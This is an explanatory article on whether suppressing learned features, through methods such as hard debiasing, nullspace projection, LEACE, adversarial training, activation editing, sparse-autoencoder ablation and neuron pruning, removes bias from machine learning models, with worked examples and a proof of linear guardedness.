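# Whether suppressing learned features reliably removes bias from machine learning models

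## What counts as removing a feature and what counts as removing bias

Machine learning models make predictions from patterns in past examples. A bank can train a model on earlier loan applications and its decisions about them, then use the model to score new applicants. Hospitals use such models to read X-rays, and employers use them to rank job applications. If the past decisions were discriminatory, a model that imitates them well will be discriminatory too. Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent this. In one large family of methods, developers remove or suppress what the model has learned about a person's race, sex or similar characteristic, hoping that this will also remove the unfairness.

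A characteristic that should not disadvantage anyone in a decision is usually called a protected attribute. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, lists race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth among those recognized in US law. Whether removing such an attribute "works" depends a good deal on the intended result, because people use "debiased" to describe several different results.

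### Leaving the attribute out of the data

The simplest way to remove a feature is to delete the attribute before training. This approach is called "fairness through unawareness", and specialists mostly regard it as inadequate because one can partly infer the attribute from other information, known as proxies. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the name on a CV and a person's browsing history as examples of proxies for gender. Browsing history is harder to handle because each website visit reveals little, but many visits together reveal a lot, so deleting one column doesn't solve the problem.

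For example, a lender might have 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B, with 80% of group A and 20% of group B living in the north of the city. In the past, the lender approved people with northern postcodes and refused everyone else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| North (approved in the past) | 400 | 100 |
| South (refused in the past) | 100 | 400 |

A model trained on these records without the group column will learn the rule that fits them perfectly, which is to approve applicants from the north and refuse those from the south. It approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, the same rates as the lender, so deleting the column did not reduce the disparity. Someone could also guess an applicant's group from the postcode and be right 80% of the time.

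Stanford's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text, simulates 5,000 people with a postcode-like proxy for their group. A model given the group, the proxy and each person's underlying ability to repay predicted average outcomes 10.5 percentage points apart for the two groups. With only the proxy, the gap was 14.7 points. The second model also lacked the ability measure, so removing the group column may not explain all of the increase, but it did not eliminate the gap. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) reports the effect of deleting the group column in four actual policy problems. Deletion narrowed the disparities somewhat in two education problems without closing them, had no effect in a housing-safety task, and made a model for inmates' mental health slightly less fair. Deletion can backfire when the attribute helps a model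 predict accurately for the disadvantaged group.

### Representations, learned features and probes

An X-ray has no "sex" column to delete. A neural network turns the image into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and computes the prediction from that list. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers; during training, the network learns to produce numbers that make prediction easier. A learned feature is a pattern in the representation that responds to some property of the input. It can be a single number, but is more often a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many numbers.

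Researchers can easily underestimate how many numbers in a representation carry an attribute. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) tests a method that replaces the 100 numbers supposed to carry race, gender or age in a 512-number representation of face photographs. A simple classifier could still identify each attribute from the altered numbers, and its accuracy fell by less than 1%.

A classifier used in this way is called a probe, a small model trained to predict an attribute from a representation. Its accuracy is meaningful only when compared with random guessing, which would be right 50% of the time for two genders and 14.3% for seven race categories. Many studies instead report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

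### Three claims behind the word "debiased"

A developer who announces a debiased model may be making any of these claims:

1. Inference: nobody can infer the protected attribute from the representation.
2. Use: the model's decisions do not depend on the attribute.
3. Outcomes: decisions, or errors, do not differ between groups.

Probes test the claim that an attribute can no longer be inferred from a model's representations. A high score refutes the claim, while a low score shows only that this kind of probe failed. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased the linear traces of sex, race and age (those a weighted sum can detect) from representations of chest X-rays. For the model RAD-DINO, the AUROC of a linear probe for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683, but a small neural network probe still scored 0.994.

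Testing whether a model uses information requires an intervention, because a probe shows only that the information can be read from the model's representation. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) intervened on the language model BERT. They found the directions that revealed a grammatical property, removed them until no linear probe did better than guessing, and then checked whether BERT had become worse at predicting words. Removing fine-grained parts of speech cut its accuracy from 94% to 12%. Because any damage to a representation may reduce accuracy, they also removed the same number of random directions, which left accuracy at 56%. Removing information about where a phrase begins made no difference, although a probe had read it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing.

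A matched-pair test can also check whether a model uses a protected attribute, without examining its internals. The test gives the model two inputs that differ only in a signal of that attribute and compares the decisions. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, a review by Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019), gives the example of "He went to the park" and "She went to the park". The review also shows why comparing average accuracy is a poor substitute. If a model correctly links women to "secretary" 60% of the time and men 20%, with the figures reversed for "doctor", its average accuracy is equal for the two genders even though it is stereotyping.

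The test result depends heavily on which signal the tester swaps. In the lender example, the model passes when the tester changes an applicant's group but keeps the postcode, because the decision never changes, even though changing the postcode always alters it. Some swaps make no sense. Changing "she gave birth" to "he gave birth" produces a strange test sentence, and no one can change the sex in a chest X-ray while keeping the anatomy fixed.

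Outcomes are a matter of counting, though one has to choose what to count. Write Ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision, A for the group, and Y for the true outcome, such as whether the person would repay. Demographic parity asks for equal rates of favourable decisions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, makes the comparison among people whose true outcome is the same:

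P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

For a lender, this means approving the same share of good payers in each group (equal true-positive rates) and the same share of defaulters in each group (equal false-positive rates).

COMPAS, a risk score that judges in Broward County, Florida, used when setting bail, meets neither criterion. A positive prediction here is a rating of medium or high risk, which counts against the defendant. According to the Stanford text, 57.6% of Black defendants and 33.1% of White defendants received such a rating. Among those with no new arrest within two years, the figures were 42.3% and 22.0%.

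Hardt and his co-authors objected to demographic parity for two reasons. A firm can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. It also rules out a perfect predictor when the true rates differ between groups. Equalized odds allows a perfect predictor, but it is only as good as the record of true outcomes. If the lender treats past approvals as the truth, the postcode model satisfies equalized odds because its predictions always match them. If the lender uses repayment instead, and half the people in every cell of the table would repay, the model violates equalized odds, because it approves 80% of those who would repay in group A and 20% in group B.

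These counts require knowing who belongs to which group. The UK government's *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* (2023) notes that many ways of detecting bias need demographic data. A developer who deletes the attribute everywhere therefore also loses the means of checking for bias.

### Why one claim does not deliver another

A model can encode an attribute without using it, and it can use the attribute without causing groups to fare differently.

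*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that adds three numbers. One internal unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, and another holds the sum of all three. The output multiplies the first unit by zero and copies the second. A probe can therefore read the sum of the first two numbers perfectly from a unit that has no effect on the output.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, found much the same in hospital data. Probes recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.942, yet removing the linear information about sex lowered the AUROC for detecting lung and heart findings by less than 0.001. Probes recovered heart failure less well (0.774), but removing it lowered the detection AUROC by 0.018. Because the classifier was retrained after each removal, these drops measure how well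 a linear classifier performs without the attribute, which is close to, but not quite, how much the original classifier used it.

A removal test can also fail to detect that a model uses a feature. If a representation holds two copies of the same information and the researcher removes only the one the probe finds, the model can keep using the other. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) works through this case and reports that trained language models behave similarly.

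Stopping a model from using a feature does not by itself make outcomes equal across groups. In the X-ray study, the accuracy gap between racial groups averaged 0.069, while removing race lowered accuracy by 0.0015. When Kim and colleagues removed race from six models, the gap fell only from 0.071 to 0.070. They think the gap comes from differences between the groups in how often findings occur and how they look, which removing race from the model would not change.

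A model can also reach equal outcomes by using the protected attribute more. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained networks on photographs of faces under increasing pressure towards demographic parity. In 71 of 72 combinations of task and protected attribute, stronger pressure made the attribute easier for a probe to recover. The networks were separating the groups internally, which allowed them in effect to apply a different standard to each. In US legal terms, a network can reduce disparate impact (a neutral-looking practice harming one group substantially more) through disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their group).

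Outcomes can also improve while the attribute remains clearly readable. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports interventions on learned features that cut measured gender and race bias by 6–34% without impairing the model's ability to recognise demographics from names. After the erasure that left sex readable at 0.994 in Askari and Golnari's study, the model still missed disease more often in patients under 40 than in the reference age group, but the gap narrowed from 0.136 to 0.101.

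Removing a feature does guarantee demographic parity under two strong assumptions: the representation has exactly the same distribution in every group, and the decision depends on the representation alone, with one cut-off for everybody. "Exactly the same" means that no probe of any kind could predict the group better than guessing, a much stronger condition than defeating linear probes. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that removal can widen the equalized-odds gap when true rates differ between groups. On the Dutch dataset, with that difference deliberately widened, near-complete removal lowered the best probe's score from 0.77 to 0.52 and the demographic-parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01, but raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31.

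Even if the attribute is missing from the final representation, the model may still have used it. If two groups really differ, the earlier stages of the network can make their representations match only by handling similar people from different groups differently. The attribute may be missing because those stages relied on it.

### Social bias and misleading cues

Much of the research on debiasing uses "bias" in a different sense, to mean a shortcut, which is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no causal connection to it. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) defines a "bias attribute" this way. For example, a model may recognise cows by the grass behind them. The natural test for this kind of bias is accuracy on cases where the cue is missing, such as a cow on a beach.

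The same methods are used to remove shortcuts and social bias, and sometimes the two problems coincide, as when an X-ray model relies on signs of a patient's sex instead of signs of disease. But a shortcut is an error when judged against trusted labels, whereas with social bias the labels themselves may be the problem. If postcode perfectly predicts a lender's past approvals, for example, an engineer looking for shortcuts would find no cases where the two disagree. Unlike the grass in a photo of a cow, a protected attribute can also be truly relevant to the prediction, as sex is to breast cancer.

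Good results on shortcut benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of fairness between groups, and debiasing methods don't always get good results. On UrbanCars, one such benchmark, most of these methods did worse on the hardest group of images than a classifier with no debiasing.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

Mathematical proofs can settle whether a stated class of probes can infer a removed attribute and, under further assumptions, can also settle the claim about outcomes. Trying to recover the attribute tests only the claim about inference, and is better at refuting that claim than confirming it. Measuring decisions after removal tests the claim about outcomes, and comparing matched pairs also tests whether the model uses the attribute.

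When a model's outputs already look fair, outcome figures add little, and researchers have to alter its learned features to find out whether it still uses the attribute. Tests for side effects show whether the removal also removed something else. They do not test any of the claims directly, but without them a drop in performance or a narrower gap is hard to interpret. Deployed systems provide the most relevant evidence about outcomes, but outsiders can seldom examine their internals, so the claims about inference and use often go untested in these systems.

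## How the removal methods work

Most removal methods build on one piece of vector arithmetic. Take a representation x and a direction u of length 1. The dot product x·u, which multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results, measures how far x points along u. Subtracting that amount of u gives

x′ = x − (x·u)u

and x′ no longer points along u at all, since x′·u = x·u − x·u = 0. Everything at right angles to u stays the same.

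Developers have to decide where the direction u comes from, how many directions to remove, what value to leave in their place and whether to retrain the model. Each method also relies on its own definition of bias, which is often unstated. Most of these definitions concern what someone can infer from a representation or what information a model uses. Few methods are designed to equalize outcomes directly.

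### Projecting out a gender direction

Researchers first applied this arithmetic to gender bias in word embeddings, tables that give every word a fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used a public embedding that represents each of 3 million words and phrases from Google News with 300 numbers. Their main method, hard debiasing, starts by finding a gender direction g. They took ten word pairs, including she–he, woman–man and Mary–John, and computed each word's offset from the midpoint of its pair. Then they used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these offsets vary most. A single pair would be less reliable because "man", for example, is also a verb and an exclamation.

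The next step, "neutralize", applies the subtraction to every word w that should have no gender:

w′ = w − (w·g)g

It then rescales the result to length 1. A further step, "equalize", deals with pairs such as grandmother and grandfather. In the original embedding, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother", partly for reasons unrelated to g. Equalizing replaces the non-gender parts of the two words with their average and places the words symmetrically on either side of zero along g. Every neutralized word is then equally far from both. However, equalizing also removes real differences in meaning, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb for exempting someone from a new regulation.

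Hard debiasing needs word lists, but no data about people and no retraining of the embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions and their own judgement to list 218 gender-specific words, such as "brother" and "businesswoman". A linear classifier extended the list to 6,449 words across the full vocabulary. The method preserves gender in these words and treats all others as neutral, so errors in the list cause errors in the debiasing.

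The definition of bias here is geometric. Direct bias is the average overlap between the neutral words N and the gender direction:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

The cosine is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 or −1 for parallel ones. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 1 the formula averages the overlaps, while at c = 0 it counts any overlap in full, however small. Neutralizing brings this measure to zero by construction.

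A small example with invented numbers shows what can remain after a feature is removed. Suppose each word has two coordinates. The first measures gender, with positive values leaning towards "she", and the second measures some other pattern in how people use the word.

| Word | Original vector | Gender coordinate deleted | Rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
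| receptionist | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| captain | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) | (0, −1) |
| engineer | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) | (0, −1) |

After the deletion, no word leans towards "she" or "he", and direct bias is zero. But "nurse" is still close to "receptionist", and "captain" to "engineer". Once the vectors are rescaled to length 1, the two pairs are as far apart as before. Anyone who knows that "nurse" used to lean female can guess from the second coordinate that "receptionist" did too.

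Bolukbasi and colleagues did consider associations among neutral words, which they called indirect bias. They noticed that "receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football", and they measured how much of the similarity between two words v and w comes from gender:

β(w, v) = (w·v − cos(w⊥, v⊥)) / (w·v)

Here w⊥ and v⊥ are the word vectors without their component along g. For "receptionist" and "softball", β was 67%. But β, like the deletion, covers only what lies along g. For "nurse" and "receptionist" in the table, w·v is 1 and the cosine after deletion is also 1, so β is 0 and none of their similarity counts as gender-related.

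They also offered a softer version, for users who want to keep more of the original embedding. It looks for one matrix T, applied to all words, that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

W holds all the word vectors, N the neutral ones and B the gender direction. The left-hand term penalizes changes in the similarities between words, and the right-hand term penalizes remaining overlap between neutral words and gender. λ sets the weight of the overlap penalty. The team used 0.2, and a very large λ gives the same result as full neutralizing.

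### Repeating the projection until a classifier fails

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let labelled data choose the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, assumes that a representation is biased if a linear classifier can predict the protected attribute from it better than by always guessing the most common group. It works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representations.
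2. Take the direction w₁ that the classifier uses and project it out of every representation.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered representations, project out its direction w₂, and continue until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

The vectors that a linear classifier maps to zero form its nullspace, hence the name. The directions from different rounds are at right angles to each other, so with two groups, and each direction scaled to length 1, the whole procedure amounts to

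x′ = x − (x·w₁)w₁ − (x·w₂)w₂ − … − (x·wₙ)wₙ

Each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors and trained 300 classifiers, one after another, on BERT representations of biographies.

The labels for the word vectors came from the same she–he direction that hard debiasing deletes. The labelled set contained the 7,500 words leaning furthest towards each gender and 7,500 neutral ones. Hard debiasing removes the direction itself, whereas this method removes whatever helps a classifier predict the labels. In the four-word example, a classifier trained on the hard-debiased vectors would separate the pairs using the second coordinate. Projecting that out as well moves all four words to (0, 0), which removes the clusters along with everything else the table recorded about the words. Real vectors have hundreds of other coordinates, so the loss is much less drastic,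 but the example shows why the number of removed directions matters.

To use the method in a neural network, the developer trains the network as usual and then splits it into an encoder, which produces the representation, and a final linear layer, which makes the decision. The developer inserts the projection between the two and retrains only the final layer. The developer needs protected-attribute labels to fit the projection and task labels, such as each person's profession, to retrain the layer.

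Even when gender can't be predicted across a whole set of biographies, it may still be predictable among the nurses alone. This matters for fairness because equalized odds compares people with the same true outcome, in this case the same profession. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

The method is designed to keep the attribute from influencing decisions, not to equalize outcomes. It leaves in place any information that only a nonlinear classifier could use, and it assumes that the training data resemble the data the system will process later.

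### Erasing the linear signal in one step

Dozens of projections may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes replacing them with a single projection that removes the direction between the two groups' average vectors. This makes the averages coincide, so a linear classifier can no longer distinguish the groups. A few extreme examples can distort an average, so the paper also includes a variant based on a kind of median.

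*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a formula that removes the same linear signal while changing the representations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the average representation, E[x], and then applies W, a "whitening" matrix. Whitening rescales and rotates the data so that it has the same spread in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. P then picks out the part of the whitened vector that varies with the attribute. W⁺ reverses the whitening of that part, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

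For two groups, the formula simplifies. Let d be the difference between the group averages and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how widely each number varies and how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. If Σ has an inverse, then

r(x) = x − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[x])] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Every representation moves along the line d between the group averages. How far it moves depends on all its numbers together.

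Suppose a representation has two numbers, each averaging zero. The groups' averages differ by 2 on the first number and are equal on the second. The first number has variance 3, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. An orthogonal projection sets the first number to zero, turning (3, 1) into (0, 1). LEACE replaces the first number with its best linear estimate from the second, turning (3, 1) into (1, 1). Because the groups have the same average on the second number, the estimate contains no linear information about the group. The average squared change is 2 for LEACE and 3 for the orthogonal projection.

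Mathematicians call LEACE's slanted projection oblique. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved that the ordinary subtraction x − (x·u)u, where u is taken from the difference between group averages, is the special case of LEACE for data that are already standardized. They also point out that developers can fold such edits into a model's weights, so the edited model runs no slower than the original.

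LEACE needs attribute labels for the data used to compute the averages and covariances. It doesn't retrain the model, although a developer may refit the final classifier. Like the iterative method, it defines bias as linear predictability, and it guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess on the data used to fit LEACE. It can also handle a numerical attribute, such as age in years, if prediction error is measured as squared error.

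In a network with many layers, an edit in one layer changes the inputs to all later layers, so formulas fitted separately to each layer of the unedited network may not remove the concept completely. *LEACE* therefore includes a procedure called concept scrubbing. It fits and applies an edit at the first layer, passes the edited numbers to the next layer, and repeats the process through the last layer.

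LEACE removes only differences between group averages. Suppose a number in the representation is 1 for half of group A, −1 for the other half, and 0 for everyone in group B. Both groups average zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the number still identifies each person's group because the result is 1 for group A and 0 for group B.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to reach information of this kind by replacing the linear classifier with a neural network. Write f(x) for the network's score, which is positive when it favours one group, negative when it favours the other and zero when it is undecided. The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the score rises fastest at x. The method moves each representation to where a straight-line approximation of the score reaches zero:

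x′ = x − f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

If f is linear, ∇f is the same everywhere and the formula reduces to one round of nullspace projection. If f is nonlinear, the direction depends on the representation. This procedure is also repeated with newly trained networks, and it still leaves any information that those networks fail to detect.

### Training an encoder against an adversary

Adversarial training changes the encoder so that it produces representations without the attribute, whereas projection methods leave the encoder unchanged. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, applied adversarial training to tweets using three connected networks. An encoder h turns the tweet into a vector. A classifier c uses the vector for the main task, such as telling positive from negative sentiment, and a second classifier, the adversary, uses it to predict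 the tweeter's race, gender or age.

With L for the prediction error, y for the task label and z for the protected attribute, training pursues two goals at once:

- Adjust the adversary to reduce L(adv(h(x)), z).
- Adjust the encoder and the task classifier to reduce L(c(h(x)), y) − λL(adv(h(x)), z).

The minus sign rewards the encoder when the adversary does badly, and λ sets how much weight this gets relative to doing the task well. The two goals often conflict because the same words may be useful for both the task and the adversary's predictions.

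In practice, developers put a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. Neural networks learn by sending a correction signal backwards from the error through each layer. The reversal layer passes the encoder's representation to the adversary unchanged, but multiplies the correction signal by −λ on its way back to the encoder. The same error therefore trains the adversary to predict the attribute better and pushes the encoder towards representations that make this prediction harder.

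The position of the gradient reversal layer matters because if training pushed the adversary itself to fail, the network could keep all the information about the attribute and flip the correct answer at the end. *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination* (2018) describes this as throwing the game. An adversary is useful only if training makes it predict the attribute as well as possible, so that its failure can be explained by the representation.

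The approach needs task and attribute labels for its training data, and it trains the whole network. The attribute labels can themselves be predictions. Elazar and Goldberg took their race labels from a dataset that had predicted race from each writer's location and wording, and they kept only labels with more than 80% confidence. More recent work applies the same method in other settings. *FedAU2* (2025), for example, applies it to recommender systems, where the representation is the vector the system keeps for each user, the task is to recommend suitable items, and the adversary predicts the user's gender or age.

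Elazar and Goldberg defined an attribute as leaked if a newly trained probe can predict it better than chance. This definition is broader than the linear one, but training guards against leakage only to one adversary as it changes during training. A different adversary, or one trained from scratch afterwards, may still be able to predict the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg tried to reduce this risk with larger adversaries, a higher λ and several adversaries at once, each starting from different random weights.

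### Editing directions in a running language model

Large language models are expensive to retrain, so many newer methods instead change a model's activations while it runs. Activations are the vectors of numbers that each layer computes for every token, which is a word or piece of a word in the text. To find a direction for race, researchers can run the model on otherwise similar texts that signal different races, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other.

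The simplest edit, zero ablation, sets an activation v's component along the unit feature direction u to zero, using the formula v′ = v − (v·u)u. But zero isn't necessarily a neutral value. If texts about men average 14 along u and texts about women average 10, a value of 0 is far from both, and later layers may never have received anything like it in training. Steering, a common alternative, adds a fixed vector to every activation. This doesn't close the gap between the groups, because it moves both by the same amount.

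Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used affine concept editing, a technique that Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose had studied as a way of controlling when models refuse requests. It sets the component to a chosen value b:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here b is the midpoint between the two group averages along u. In the example b is 12, so a component of 15 falls by 3 and a component of 10 rises by 2. Every activation then has a component of 12 along u, because v′·u = v·u − (v·u − b) = b.

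Karvonen and Marks got their directions from an existing set of short, synthetic decision scenarios with labels for race and gender. At each layer, they:

1. averaged the activations over all tokens for each group;
2. subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1, which gave u;
3. computed the midpoint b;
4. applied the edit for race and gender together, at every token of every new input.

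The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and needs no labels for new inputs, so it is practical for screening job applications, where the employer may not know an applicant's race.

Karvonen and Marks also call dividing by the standard deviation "whitening", but it is simpler than the whitening in LEACE. It rescales each number separately, ignoring correlations, and the method doesn't reverse it afterwards. As a result, u generally doesn't point along the original difference between the group averages. For example, if the averages differ by (2, 1) and the standard deviations are 2 and 1, dividing gives (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves the averages differing by (0.5, −0.5). A linear classifier could still use this difference, so this kind of affine concept editing lacks LEACE's guarantee.

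Karvonen and Marks define bias as what a matched-pair test measures, such as a gap in interview rates. They wanted to neutralise an attribute's influence on the decisions being tested without erasing everything the model has learned about that attribute. The edited model may still associate nurses with caregiving, for example.

### Switching off sparse-autoencoder features

A single direction is a blunt tool if a model represents several different things about gender. Sparse autoencoders offer smaller pieces. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write each activation x as a sum:

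x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is the fixed direction of a learned feature, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is on input x. The constant b is an offset, and ε(x) is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time. The autoencoder in this work had 64 times as many features as the activation has entries. People can often work out what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it.

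Removing a feature means setting its activity to zero, which subtracts fᵢ(x)vᵢ from the activation. Unlike a projection, this changes nothing when the feature is inactive. Zero is also a more natural value here, since most features are zero most of the time. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* argues that, with a well-trained autoencoder, zeroing a feature amounts to setting the original activation to its average along that feature. The edit leaves the error term ε(x) unchanged. This term accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations in Marks and colleagues' work, and it may contain information about the attribute.

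The hard part is choosing the features. Testing thousands of them one by one would be slow, so Marks and colleagues estimate each feature's effect on an output m from the gradient:

effect of zeroing feature i ≈ −fᵢ(x) × ∂m/∂fᵢ

To estimate each feature's influence more accurately, the SHIFT procedure adds up gradients at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. A person then inspects the most influential features and switches off those that should have no bearing on the task.

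SHIFT is designed for a case in which methods based on labels fail. A classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but in its training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The gender and profession labels were therefore identical, so erasing everything that predicts one would erase everything that predicts the other. A person reading the features can still separate them, because a feature that responds to "she" looks different from one that responds to hospital work. SHIFT therefore needs human judgement instead of the attribute labels that other methods need. It leaves the language model as it is, and retraining the final classifier is optional.

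Other papers use labelled data to replace some of the human judgement about which features to remove. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) chooses features automatically, using texts labelled for both profession and gender. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) tries removing between 1 and 200 of the features that most influence gender prediction and uses the number that gives the best profession classifier. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier that relies on few features narrows the set of candidates, and a person then identifies the ones linked to gender.

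*Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, by Shan and Mueller, compares two ways of ranking features. Attribution picks the features with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer, while correlation picks those most active when a particular group appears. They took the top 100 features per layer from each ranking. They count a feature's influence as bias only if the attribute involved, such as gender, is irrelevant to the task. Using gender to match people to professions is therefore bias, but using it to guess whether a name is male or female is legitimate.

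A feature that influences biased answers may be reducing the bias, in which case removing it increases the bias. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) therefore measures the direction of each feature's effect rather than assuming it. It zeroes each feature separately and subtracts the bias score before the edit from the score after it.

### Pruning neurons and attention heads

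Pruning removes parts of the network itself. It needs no autoencoder, but it is less precise because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, look for neurons that react to a change of group. They wrote pairs of unfinished prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "The [old/young] neighbor knocked on the door. The resident decided", and recorded every neuron's activity on both. A neuron's score is the absolute difference between its average activities on the two prompts, averaged over all the pairs P in a category such as age or religion:

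BiasScore = (1/|P|) Σ |mean activity on prompt 1 − mean activity on prompt 2|

The English set has 70 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair must split into the same number of tokens, so that they differ only in the attribute. Martra and colleagues then set to zero all the weights into and out of the highest-scoring neurons, between 1 and 40 per experiment. The change applies to every future input, and they do no further training.

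The pruning score counts any sensitivity to the attribute as bias, which is a very broad definition. It also ignores the sign of the difference. If two neurons both change their activity by 0.5 between "old" and "young", they get the same score and pruning removes both, even if one makes a stereotyped continuation more likely and the other makes it less likely.

Zero may not be a neutral value for a neuron, just as it may not be for a direction. Mean ablation, which fixes the neuron at its average activity, avoids extreme values. *GKnow* (2026) notes that both methods are widely used and that bias research more often reports zeroing.

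Other researchers prune attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In *Attention Pruning*, Dasu, Rashid and Gupta (2025) look for the set of heads whose removal lowers a measure of gender bias while keeping the model useful. There are too many possible sets to test each one on the full model, so they train small stand-in models to predict the effects of removing a given set. They then search with simulated annealing, a random search that accepts worse candidates less often as it goes on. This method directly targets measured bias in the outputs, so it depends heavily on the choice of measure.

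Which components get pruned also depends on the prompts used to select them. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) distinguishes between choosing neurons or attention heads for one prompt, choosing them for a whole context, and choosing them in one context for use in another. Only the last resembles a developer's situation before release, when future prompts are unknown.

| Method | What it treats as bias | Labels or judgement needed | What is retrained | What it leaves in place |
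|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | Overlap of neutral words with a gender direction | Word pairs and a list of gendered words | Nothing | Clusters of words that share other coordinates |
| Iterative nullspace projection | Linear predictability of the attribute | Attribute labels; task labels for the final layer | Final layer | Nonlinear information |
| LEACE | Linear predictability of the attribute | Attribute labels | Nothing, or the final classifier | Group differences other than in averages |
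| Adversarial training | Predictability by an adversary | Attribute and task labels | Whole network | Whatever the adversary misses |
| Affine concept editing | Different decisions for matched candidates | Texts labelled by group | Nothing | Information outside the chosen directions |
| Sparse-autoencoder ablation | Influence of features irrelevant to the task | Human judgement or attribute labels | Nothing, or the final classifier | Unselected features and the error term |
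| Neuron pruning | Reaction to a change of group | Matched prompts | Nothing | All other neurons and the attention heads |

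## What has been proved about removal

A proof can cover every predictor of a given kind, not just the probes trained for an experiment. For linear predictors, the main result is that exact removal is possible. The negative theorems mostly concern later use of the altered representation for a task.

### Linear guardedness means equal averages

*LEACE* proves that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same average representation. A linear predictor gives each person a score b + w·x, and a loss measures how badly that score predicts the person's group. A representation x is linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant score. A loss is convex if the loss at an average of scores is never higher than the average of the losses at those scores. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the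 loss that most classifiers minimise in training.

Suppose every group has the same average representation. If we replace each person's score from any linear predictor, with weights w and bias b, with the average score of their group, the average loss can't increase because the loss is convex. A group's average score is b plus w·(its average representation), so everyone now has the same score. This constant predictor does at least as well as the original, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant one.

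Now suppose the averages differ. Write g = 1 for group A and g = 0 for group B, and let p be group A's share of the population. Under squared error, the best constant guess is p. Adding a linear term gives the prediction p + w·(x − E[x]), whose average squared error is

Var(g) − 2w·Cov(x, g) + Var(w·x)

Var(g) is the error of the constant guess. The covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the group averages, so it isn't zero. If w is a small step in the direction of Cov(x, g), the middle term lowers the error in proportion to the step's size, while the last term raises it only in proportion to the size squared. A small enough step therefore has a lower error than the constant guess, and guardedness fails if this happens for even one loss function. *LEACE* makes the equivalent argument for cross-entropy.

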